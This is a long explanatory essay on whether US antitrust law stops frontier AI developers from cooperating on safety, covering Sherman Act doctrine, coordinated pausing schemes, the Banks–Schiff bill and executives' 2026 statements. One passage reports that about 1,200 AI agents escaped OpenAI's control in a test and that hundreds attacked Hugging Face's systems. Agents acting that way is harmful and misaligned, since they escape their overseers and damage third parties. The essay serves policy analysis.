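# Does antitrust law really stop AI developers from cooperating on safety?

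## The dispute and the law behind it

Antitrust law forbids competing companies from agreeing on how hard they will compete. Its usual target is the cartel, a group of rivals who raise prices or restrict supply together. In 2026, a dispute began in the United States over whether the law also stops the companies that build the most capable AI models from working together to make those models safer.

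On September 12 of that year Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the coordination this would take was "legally challenging" and would "require government support". The law firm Holland & Knight quotes a footnote in which he named "waivers of antitrust restrictions" as one possible form of that support. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and needed no waiver to do it. According to the Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks seemed to concern safety work and not a slowdown. So the two men may not have disagreed about the law, since each could be right about a different kind of cooperation.

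A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI (which some reports call xAI). Safety cooperation is anything rival developers do together to reduce harm from AI, from sharing data about an attack to agreeing to slow down. The most far-reaching kind is a pacing agreement, in which rivals agree to slow, pause or set conditions on developing or releasing more capable models. The question is whether developers would act differently if the antitrust risk were gone.

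### Section 1 and what counts as an agreement

The most important rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints. Taken literally, it would outlaw much ordinary business, since most contracts restrain somebody.

Section 1 covers only agreements; other provisions deal with monopolies and mergers. A company that decides alone to hold back a model does not violate Section 1, even if customers would have liked the model sooner. Several companies that each slow down while watching the others do not violate it either. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by rivals is not enough on its own. The Indian Express gives the example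 of four carmakers. Each may decide that its next car needs a new safety feature before it goes on sale, but they may not promise one another that none of them will build a faster car for some years.

Something close to this happened late in 2026. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model (the first and most expensive stage of building it) by at least six weeks. Within hours OpenAI's leaders published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If each company decided independently, Section 1 does not apply to either announcement.

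Courts can infer an agreement from what rivals say and do, even if it was never written down or spoken. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging a pact to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes their complaint as built from the companies' public statements. Such a case depends on whether executives who applaud one another's proposals have thereby agreed to anything.

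### Two ways of judging an agreement

Once there is an agreement, a court has to choose how to judge it, and the choice often settles the case.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without considering good motives or any other justification. Judges reserve this rule for types of conduct that almost always harm competition: fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up markets, and restricting output. A promise among developers to stop training or releasing models looks a lot like restricting output.

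Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the test the Supreme Court used in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the restraint harms competition in some market. The defendants must then offer a procompetitive reason for it. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit. Such cases are slow and expensive, but defendants have a real chance of winning.

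A restriction can qualify for the milder test instead of the harsher one if it is an ancillary restraint, meaning that it is reasonably necessary to a larger, lawful collaboration. For example, if two developers test each other's models and promise to keep the results confidential, a court would judge that promise as part of the testing. The Supreme Court went further in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. It said output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot offer its product unless the competitors agree on some rules. AI developers would like to use that reasoning, but they can and do sell models without any agreement on the pace of development.

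Under the rule of reason, the only benefits that count are benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A developer can still argue that joint testing makes products better, which buyers want, but it will have a much harder time arguing that competition in AI is itself too dangerous. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts are unlikely to entertain that argument, though he says they might be more charitable to a monitored pause, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies.

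### Who can sue, and who can promise not to

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Private plaintiffs can sue for treble damages, and the FTC says businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits.

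Because so many people can sue, it matters who offers protection. An exemption is a statute that puts specified conduct outside antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one in 2026 that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data.

A safe harbor protects conduct that meets stated conditions from some or all antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act comes close to one for joint research by guaranteeing that courts will judge qualifying projects, and bodies that develop technical standards, under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight considers the existing statutory safe harbors only partial protection for a pacing agreement.

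Agency guidance is weaker. It tells companies how the Justice Department or the FTC intends to enforce the law, either in general or for one proposed project, through a Justice Department business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this guidance does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, though judges may find it persuasive. Agencies can also withdraw it. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies' general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors described "safety zones" that would normally escape challenge, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024, opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and had issued no replacement by July.

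"Waiver", the word used in the 2026 debate, is a looser term for relief of this sort. It blurs the difference between an agency's promise and one backed by a statute, which matters to a company's lawyers. A letter from the Justice Department is enough for a developer worried only about the department itself, but a developer worried about a class action needs a promise backed by a statute. Antitrust specialists also disagree about which form relief should take. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many of them wanted guidance. One preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes, which a general counsel would see as the problem with it.

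### A ladder of safety cooperation

Whether antitrust law permits safety cooperation depends on what the developers do. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation under European Union competition law, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sorted a similar range under US law. Five forms, in rising order of legal risk, cover most of the present dispute. The risk rises as the subject gets closer to what the companies compete on, and as each company gives up more of its freedom to decide alone.

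1. Sharing technical threat data. Developers tell one another about attacks, weaknesses in models, malicious users and defenses that work. The Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity that well-designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement was about technical details and did not cover prices, costs or strategic plans.
2. Joint testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Nobody had to hold anything back. Felstead regrets that the exercise stopped at released models, but that limit also kept the legal risk down: tests of an unreleased model would show a rival what is coming and perhaps when.
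3. Common standards. Developers agree on how to measure a danger, or on what safeguards a model needs before release. Standards can make safety claims comparable and still shut out smaller firms that cannot afford to comply. A standard that fixes when a model may go on sale starts to look like an agreement about output.
4. Sharing release plans. Developers tell one another when they expect to train or release models, without promising to wait. Courts generally weigh a bare exchange of information under the rule of reason, but this is information that rivals normally guard. If releases then slow down across the industry, the exchange becomes evidence that the companies had an understanding.
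5. A pacing agreement. Developers commit to slow, pause or meet conditions before going on. This is the rung with a serious risk of per se condemnation.

This order holds for typical cases, but a badly designed standard could be riskier than a careful exchange of dates, and the arrangements on the top rung vary a good deal. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer pauses work on the model, other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once safeguards meet a set threshold. Felstead compares four versions of this scheme. If each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If the companies sign a contract with one another, the risk is considerable. If each signs separately with the same outside auditor,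 they have a better argument for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. If a law orders the pause, obeying it is not a conspiracy, so there is no antitrust problem.

To make a private pause credible, rivals will want firm commitments, notice of failures, inspection and some penalty for cheating. These features also make the pause easy to prosecute because, as Felstead observes, they prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding is harder to attack in court but also harder to rely on.

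Amodei's plan is for developers in democratic countries to set common safety standards and also to limit the rate of AI progress. No one has reported that the safety discussions Lehane was talking about extend to such limits.

### When is an obstacle the one that matters?

An obstacle is a binding constraint if removing it alone would change what developers do. If Congress exempted all safety cooperation from antitrust law, developers would still want the same customers and still have trouble checking what a rival was training. Antitrust is binding if they would nevertheless start cooperating in ways they now avoid. Otherwise it is not binding, even if the legal risk is real.

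The test can mislead when two obstacles are each enough to stop something, because removing only one changes nothing and so neither counts as binding by itself. Antitrust and distrust may both be obstacles of this kind on the top rung. Felstead argues that even if developers could verify a pause and were ready to sign an agreement, their lawyers might have good reason to advise against it. Antitrust could therefore make no difference now but become decisive once verification works. It could also be binding on one rung and irrelevant on another.

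Four different claims run together in the public argument.

One explanation is that the legal risk is real and decisive. In Felstead's version, the risk can stop a project even if the developers would win in court, because a company's general counsel has to decide whether the company wants years of litigation and may say no. The best evidence would be a specific project that rivals had agreed on, could pay for and could verify, but dropped on legal advice. The next best would be cooperation that starts soon after legal protection arrives, and only on the subjects it covers.

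Another possibility is that the antitrust risk is real but something else would stop cooperation anyway. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, points to cutthroat competition among technology executives and to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who does not want to join such a cartel. If this is right, developers would not make full use of even the safest rungs of the ladder, and an exemption would change little. A company openly refusing a slowdown for commercial reasons would also be evidence for this explanation. The law might still hold back one company while another does not want to cooperate.

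A more forgiving reading is that cautious lawyers exaggerate the risk in good faith. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. Even if that is correct, a mistaken fear of the law could still stop projects, though the remedy would differ from the one needed if the fear were sound. Signs that lawyers are exaggerating the risk would include legal advice much stricter than anything enforcers or courts have done, and projects that go ahead after a business review letter with no change in the statute.

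The last claim is that antitrust is a pretext, a reason the companies give but do not act on. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A commercial benefit does not prove pretext, since a company can stand to gain from an exemption and still fear a lawsuit. Internal documents that give a different reason from the public one would come close to proof, as would a company's refusal of narrow protection for safety work while it held out for protection that also covered its commercial dealings.

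Outsiders will rarely see such documents, because legal advice is usually confidential, so they have to judge developers by their conduct. The most useful sign is whether developers use the easy ways to find out where they stand legally. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has said that anyone at a frontier developer who brings him a concern "would get a meeting". A company that wants to cooperate on safety but fears federal enforcers has good reason to bring him a specific proposal. A company that mainly fears private plaintiffs has less reason, since Woodward cannot stop them from suing, so staying away would not by itself show bad faith.

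## What AI developers have said about antitrust

AI companies keep their legal advice private, but their leaders have been making public promises and requests about cooperation with rivals for eight years. In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, pledged in its charter that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

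Keeping that promise would put OpenAI at the top of the ladder of safety cooperation, or perhaps beyond it. OpenAI planned to settle the details with the other project case by case, and an agreement between two competitors that one will stop competing is close to the center of what Section 1 forbids. OpenAI did not mention antitrust in the charter or ask any government for permission. In 2018 the promise was remote and required nothing of OpenAI at the time, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's lawyers would have advised if the company had needed to act on it.

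In June 2023, Anthropic said that regulators should issue guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits, without singling out one form of cooperation. It was responding to a US Commerce Department agency's request for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. Guidance is a mild form of relief, and asking for it would suit a company whose lawyers are unsure what the law allows. The antitrust agencies later reduced the available guidance by withdrawing their collaboration guidelines.

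Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. The program did not include antitrust relief. Antitrust became a problem three months later, when Amodei proposed that the companies coordinate among themselves and requested a waiver.

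### What Amodei asked for

The September essay laid out three steps. The first was to place independent evaluators inside each developer, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Holland & Knight notes that it requires no coordination between competitors. The second step was coordination among developers in democratic countries, and Amodei's worry about antitrust concerns this step. The third was international coordination that would eventually include nondemocratic governments.

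Holland & Knight outlines what that middle step could involve. Developers might agree on checkpoints, such as requiring a model that can break into software on its own at a certain rate to pass set safety tests before further development. They might also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training runs they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. All of these are at or near the top rung.

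Amodei's request is worded more modestly. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that Amodei wrote it would help if the US government would mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part in the talks, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In the footnote on antitrust, Amodei also offered government mediation as an alternative to a waiver.

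It is unclear what level of cooperation a waiver for "conversations" would cover. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, took it to mean that competitors could talk about safety without the talks themselves creating a legal problem. Miller read it as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. On either reading, the waiver would protect the talks. Any resulting agreement to limit training would need its own protection, and a waiver wide enough to provide it would no longer be very narrow.

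Anthropic has elsewhere said that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", according to Lawfare. Those are the terms of a contract between competitors, which goes well beyond conversation. If Anthropic wants the talks to lead to such an agreement, its lawyers have good reason to worry about the later stages, even if the first meeting is harmless.

Amodei presented some companies' unwillingness to cooperate as an obstacle alongside antitrust law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him in his September essay calling regulation of every US frontier developer "the most effective method of pacing", because it would also reach companies that wouldn't cooperate voluntarily. So he expected some developers to refuse even if the government allowed cooperation. This fits the view that antitrust law stops Anthropic and any like-minded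 rivals from cooperating, while other developers have their own reasons not to.

By the end of November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the second step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. It proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of them is an antitrust waiver. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the plan included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Developers would not need a waiver to observe that wait if Congress ordered it.

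Amodei may have changed his emphasis because he concluded that a statute solves the antitrust problem more neatly than a waiver does, or because he had given up on getting rivals to agree voluntarily. He was not asking to stop or pause AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in the November essay.

### What the other developers endorsed

News outlets soon reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei. It matters what each of them agreed to, because someone can agree that AI is moving too fast without agreeing to a joint limit.

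Altman was the most specific. On September 12 he wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and he committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. This is the one step that OpenAI can take without coordinating with other developers. Constantin adds that, according to Altman, pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks.

In another post, he wrote that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but could start giving people confidence in its safety work without waiting for Congress or an antitrust exemption. He hoped other companies would learn from OpenAI's methods and propose their own. He also favored shared standards for monitoring models and for handling misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, dates the post to September 13,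 and Stan dates it to September 14.

Common standards are an intermediate form of cooperation. Altman did not claim that rivals could lawfully agree to train more slowly. He wrote that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work", and the word "begin" leaves open that some later work might need legal protection. He and Amodei therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested, but they certainly disagree about whether to start before the federal government acts.

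Chris Lehane's account is more relevant to whether antitrust law prevents cooperation, because it describes what the companies did. He said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, which relays Bloomberg. He spoke three days after Amodei's essay appeared, so if he was right, Anthropic was already working with two rivals on safety, without a waiver, when its chief executive asked for one.

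Amodei's request may still have been sincere, since he may have wanted the waiver for subjects that the existing talks avoided. That would fit Bloomberg's impression that the talks concerned safety work and not a slowdown. But the talks do rule out the broadest version of the complaint, that antitrust law keeps these companies from discussing safety at all. Lehane gave too little detail to show what level of cooperation the work involved. He also had a reason to present it favorably, because in July OpenAI had lost control of about 1,200 AI agents during a test, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

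Musk's whole endorsement was "Dario is right". He did not say whether Amodei was right about the danger, the evaluators, the joint limits or the waiver. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Musk also has a business tie to Anthropic, which is a major customer for his data-center capacity. His endorsement may be sincere, but it does not commit SpaceXAI to anything.

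The press accounts paraphrase Hassabis and do not quote him. The Indian Express reports that he agrees on the need for a slower pace, Huamani writes that he responded in agreement with Amodei's proposals, and Miller writes that he, Altman and Musk "endorsed variations". None of these accounts mentions any view of his on antitrust. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors and wider efforts to put the proposals into practice, but he insisted that a handful of entities must not control the frontier.

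At least one developer objected to the waiver itself. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote on September 13 that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. His objection was about who should decide, so it would apply even if Amodei were right about the law. Gomez also has an interest, because Cohere is a smaller competitor of the companies that would take part.

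### The Banks–Schiff bill

On July 23, seven weeks before Amodei published his essay, Senators Schiff and Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill that would protect more than conversations. They presented it mainly as a defense against distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper copy on the answers. Senator Adam Schiff's office said in a one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that Anthropic had caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

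The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of joint conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information or assistance about a listed AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI to reduce such a risk. Before restricting AI in this way, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the danger and the proposed restriction, but they would not need the department's approval.

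The listed risks are also broad. Besides theft and distillation by hostile states, they include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and any substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. They also include AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of those harms, which is close to the central concern of Amodei's essay.

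The protection comes with conditions that a cautious lawyer would read closely:

- The companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose.
- The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company that claims it has to prove its good faith and its purpose. Nothing guarantees that a private lawsuit would end early.
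- A company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls that limit other uses.
- The attorney general could still seek an injunction, even against a sincere delay, by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall.
- The government would withhold the companies' notices from the public.

The purpose test is the most likely source of trouble for a pacing agreement. A company in the lead may slow down for safety and also be glad that its rivals have slowed too. A plaintiff would argue that protecting the lead was a substantial part of the company's purpose, and the company would then have to prove otherwise. The test is much easier to pass for sharing data about an attack, because the commercial gain is usually small. The bill would therefore give its firmest protection to sharing attack data, which already carries the least legal risk.

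Congress had done little with the bill by late summer. PolicySoup's bill-tracking pages, *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026), show that the two versions went to the Senate and House Judiciary Committees. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *S5105* (2026) listed no roll-call votes. The American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version. But a broad antitrust exemption has determined opponents, including Senator Josh Hawley.

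Google was among the bill's endorsers when the sponsors announced it. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the Office of Senator Adam Schiff quoted John Connell, a Google vice president for government affairs, who welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working together on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". He did not mention delaying models in that statement. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed as endorsers.

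A list from the day of introduction is weak evidence, because a company may support a bill later or in private, or may dislike the purpose test. Still, a developer that considers antitrust the main obstacle to pacing can now support or criticize a specific text, and its position on that text would be more informative than another general appeal for relief. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that backs the bill, expects that once companies can coordinate without legal risk "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

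### What such statements can prove

None of these statements names a joint safety project that a developer abandoned on legal advice. Schiff's office wrote that legal uncertainty "discourages collaboration on threat assessments, testing, or safeguards", but it gave no example, and it was speaking for legislators and not for a company that had been through the experience. The record of developers' requests looks like this:

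| Date | Speaker | Cooperation concerned | What the speaker wanted from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Ending competition with a safer rival and helping it | Nothing |
| June 2023 | Anthropic | Safety coordination in general | Agency guidance |
| July 23, 2026 | Google | Threat sharing, standards and benchmarks | The Banks–Schiff bill |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei | Talks that could lead to joint limits on pace | A narrow waiver, or mediation |
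| September 12, 2026 | Musk | Unspecified | Nothing |
| September 12, 2026 | Hassabis | A slower pace, in paraphrase | No request reported |
| September 13, 2026 | Gomez | Rules written under a waiver | Opposed the waiver |
| September 13 or 14, 2026 | Altman | Shared safety standards | A federal framework, but no need to wait for it |
| September 15, 2026 | Lehane | Safety work of undisclosed content | No waiver needed |
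| November 30, 2026 | Amodei | A pace governed with the help of legislation | A statute |

The lack of an example of a project shelved over antitrust is some evidence against the claim that antitrust is decisive. A company can describe such a project without disclosing its lawyers' advice, and a request for antitrust relief is the natural place to do so. Anthropic made such requests in 2023 and 2026. But a company might not give an example because its partner does not want publicity, or because describing a plan to slow down alongside a rival would give plaintiffs a lead. The law's greatest effect could also go unrecorded, if engineers and executives never propose projects they expect their lawyers to reject.

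Asking for a waiver created a legal risk. According to Stan, the subscribers who sued on September 18 listed statements by Amodei, Altman and Lehane under the heading "consciousness of antitrust risk". They treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent. The legal risk is some reason to think the request was more than an excuse for doing nothing, since a company could have found a safer excuse. But Amodei may not have foreseen the lawsuit, and he had something to gain from being seen to call for caution.

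OpenAI's confidence in the law also deserves some skepticism, because a company already in talks with its rivals can hardly say publicly that it thinks the talks are illegal. Lehane would have said much the same whether OpenAI's lawyers were unconcerned or had approved only a short list of topics after weeks of argument. The fact that the talks took place is better evidence than his opinion of them. Since the lawsuit, every defendant has had another reason to word its statements with a judge in mind, so later statements may be weaker evidence of what the companies believe.

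The developers' commercial interests are large and differ from one another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might profit from a slowdown that kept it ahead, though it would also give up growth that it was about to advertise to investors. OpenAI could gain from looking responsible after the July incident, and Gomez could gain from stopping larger rivals from cooperating.

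## The case that antitrust deters safety cooperation

The most detailed argument that antitrust law holds back safety cooperation comes from outside the industry. Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, made it in a 2025 paper and two 2026 articles for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. He argues that the cooperation that could do the most good carries the most legal risk, and that uncertainty about milder forms is enough to deter companies. He does not support a general antitrust exemption for AI developers, and he thinks parts of the industry are already too concentrated.

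### Why a useful pause has to be an agreement

Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". It thinks stopping alone would only change which company was in front, and could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Felstead connects this with a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and other researchers, who described competition at the expense of safety as a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off if they cooperated but each believes it will gain by holding out.

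On this view, a pause does little good unless each company can rely on the others to stop. Section 1 applies once rivals exchange promises, but not to a company that stops on its own. Pausing alone therefore carries the least legal risk, but Anthropic expects it to achieve the least.

A lawful decision can easily become a risky agreement. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safer project, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone. But OpenAI also promised to start assisting the other project, which presumably requires that project's consent.

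### Why a court might not listen to the safety reason

A pacing agreement looks like a limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court said courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". This per se rule rests on how a class of agreements usually works. In a 2003 case about a heart drug, a federal appeals court described the rule's "virtue/vice" as allowing judges to presume harm without examining the particular agreement. A sincere safety pause might be an exception, but under the per se rule the developers would have no chance to prove it.

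Holland & Knight thinks no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a "naked" restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition. The firm contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research plan would be much easier to defend, but it would not slow anyone down. The developers' best reply is that their pause is an ancillary restraint, meaning it is part of a larger lawful project.

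Even if a court accepted that reply and applied the rule of reason, the developers would still face *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense of the engineers' ban on competitive bidding. As Felstead explains, the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition produces better results. A defendant therefore cannot win by persuading a judge that Congress was wrong about its industry.

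This is a serious problem for a pacing agreement, because the usual argument for one is that competition makes developers careless. Explaining more convincingly why no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors only makes that argument more like the engineers' argument.

A court might treat a pause differently from the engineers' ban, which covered every job, dangerous or not. Developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a specific test, then argue that they were responding to a product defect and had no objection to competition itself. That argument is stronger for a short pause after a failed test than for a general limit on each company's use of computing power.

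Officials may also be unable to promise developers more lenient treatment. One antitrust expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel in November 2026 objected to weighing lost competition against benefits such as safety. The expert said that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules this out, that the agencies lack the expertise to do it, and that people would soon demand the same treatment for other social and economic goals. An agency that shared these doubts could still issue guidance on joint testing, but it would be reluctant to say that safety can justify a slowdown.

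### How the coordinated pausing scheme would work

Felstead uses Alaga and Schuett's scheme to show that the design of a pause affects the legal risk. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and the other developers stop work on similar models until safeguards are in place. They also hold back related research.

The antitrust problem begins when other developers stop in response to one developer's test result. Suppose a test shows that Developer A's model can break into computer networks by itself. Developer B is about to release a similar model. If B also holds its model back, its customers lose a product because of a test on A's model.

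In the voluntary version, B has promised nothing. It hears about A's failure, comes under public pressure and decides for itself how to respond. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this as long as there is no hidden understanding. But B may release its model and take A's customers, and A knows this when it decides whether to report the failure.

In the formal version, A and B sign a contract that requires each to hire an outside tester, tell the other if one of its models fails, and stop certain research and development until the thresholds are met. A can now rely on B, but a customer who wanted B's model can point to a document in which B promised a competitor not to develop it. Felstead thinks the risk of per se condemnation is considerable.

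The shared-auditor version avoids a direct contract between the two companies. Each signs separately with the same auditor and agrees to pause if the auditor reports a failure at either company. This is easier to defend because the auditor is independent and can apply objective tests that leave no room for discretion. Felstead thinks the companies could reasonably argue for the rule of reason, by analogy with industries in which competitors have to coordinate to have a product at all. He also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standards body, which would make the National Cooperative Research and Production Act apply. But A's failed test would still stop B's work, and B would have little reason to sign unless it expected A to sign too.

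Each of the features that make a binding pause reliable would also, as Felstead warns, give a plaintiff evidence:

| Feature | How it helps the pause | How it helps a plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | B can stop without expecting A to carry on | It is a promise between competitors, which Section 1 requires |
| Notification | Everyone knows when to stop | It leaves messages between rivals dated just before they cut output |
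| Verification | Cheating is easier to detect | It shows that the companies monitored one another's compliance |
| Penalties | Cheating becomes less profitable | They show that the companies meant the promise to be binding |

Price-fixing cartels need similar arrangements because each member can profit by secretly breaking the deal. A judge who knows how cartels work would recognize much of this, even if the developers' motives were entirely different.

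The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not solve the problem. It covers joint research, testing and the exchange of research information, but its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or supply their products. Felstead thinks this exclusion may cover a pause. He proposes that Congress make an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. A smaller difficulty is that the act protects people who make or carry out "a contract" for a joint venture, so looser cooperation may not qualify.

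### Why uncertainty could stop lawful projects

Felstead acknowledges that his case is weaker for the lower rungs of the ladder. He thinks testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research may not raise serious antitrust concerns. If someone did sue, he thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that most such projects would survive under the rule of reason. But winning would still be expensive, and follow-on class actions and suits by state attorneys general could add to the cost.

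Safety projects are especially easy to deter because most of the benefit goes to other people. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, former FTC general counsel Abbott (2026) makes the general argument that firms unsure of the law will give up projects with uncertain private returns, even if society would gain a great deal.

Suppose, for example, that joint testing would save a developer $5 million, but its lawyers see a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over $300 million in customer losses. Treble damages would come to $900 million, so the expected cost is $18 million before legal fees. The developer would turn the project down even though its lawyers think a loss in court is very unlikely. The public might gain far more than $18 million from the testing, but the developer would not receive that money.

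The real risk of damages may be lower, because plaintiffs have to show that the agreement injured them in a way antitrust law recognizes. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes a suit in which Michigan accused oil companies of conspiring since 1979 to delay the move to renewable energy. A federal court dismissed the claims, finding most of the alleged harms too indirect and rejecting the state's theories about lost innovation. AI customers who sued over a model that was never released could face similar difficulties. This might reassure a cautious lawyer somewhat, but one dismissal in a different industry does not settle the question.

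Lawyers also have to consider whether a harmless project might lead to an antitrust violation. In Felstead's examples, two developers agree not to undercut each other's prices so that both can afford safety research, or one takes business customers and the other takes consumers to avoid duplicating work. Courts normally treat both arrangements as illegal per se. Testing a rival's unreleased model carries a subtler risk, since the tester may learn about the rival's commercial plans. Lawyers can reduce these risks with rules about who attends meetings and what they discuss, but those rules make cooperation slower and more expensive.

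In their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that a perception of antitrust hostility "may deter the development of procompetitive collaborations". They issued the guidelines partly to encourage useful projects.

### The missing guidelines

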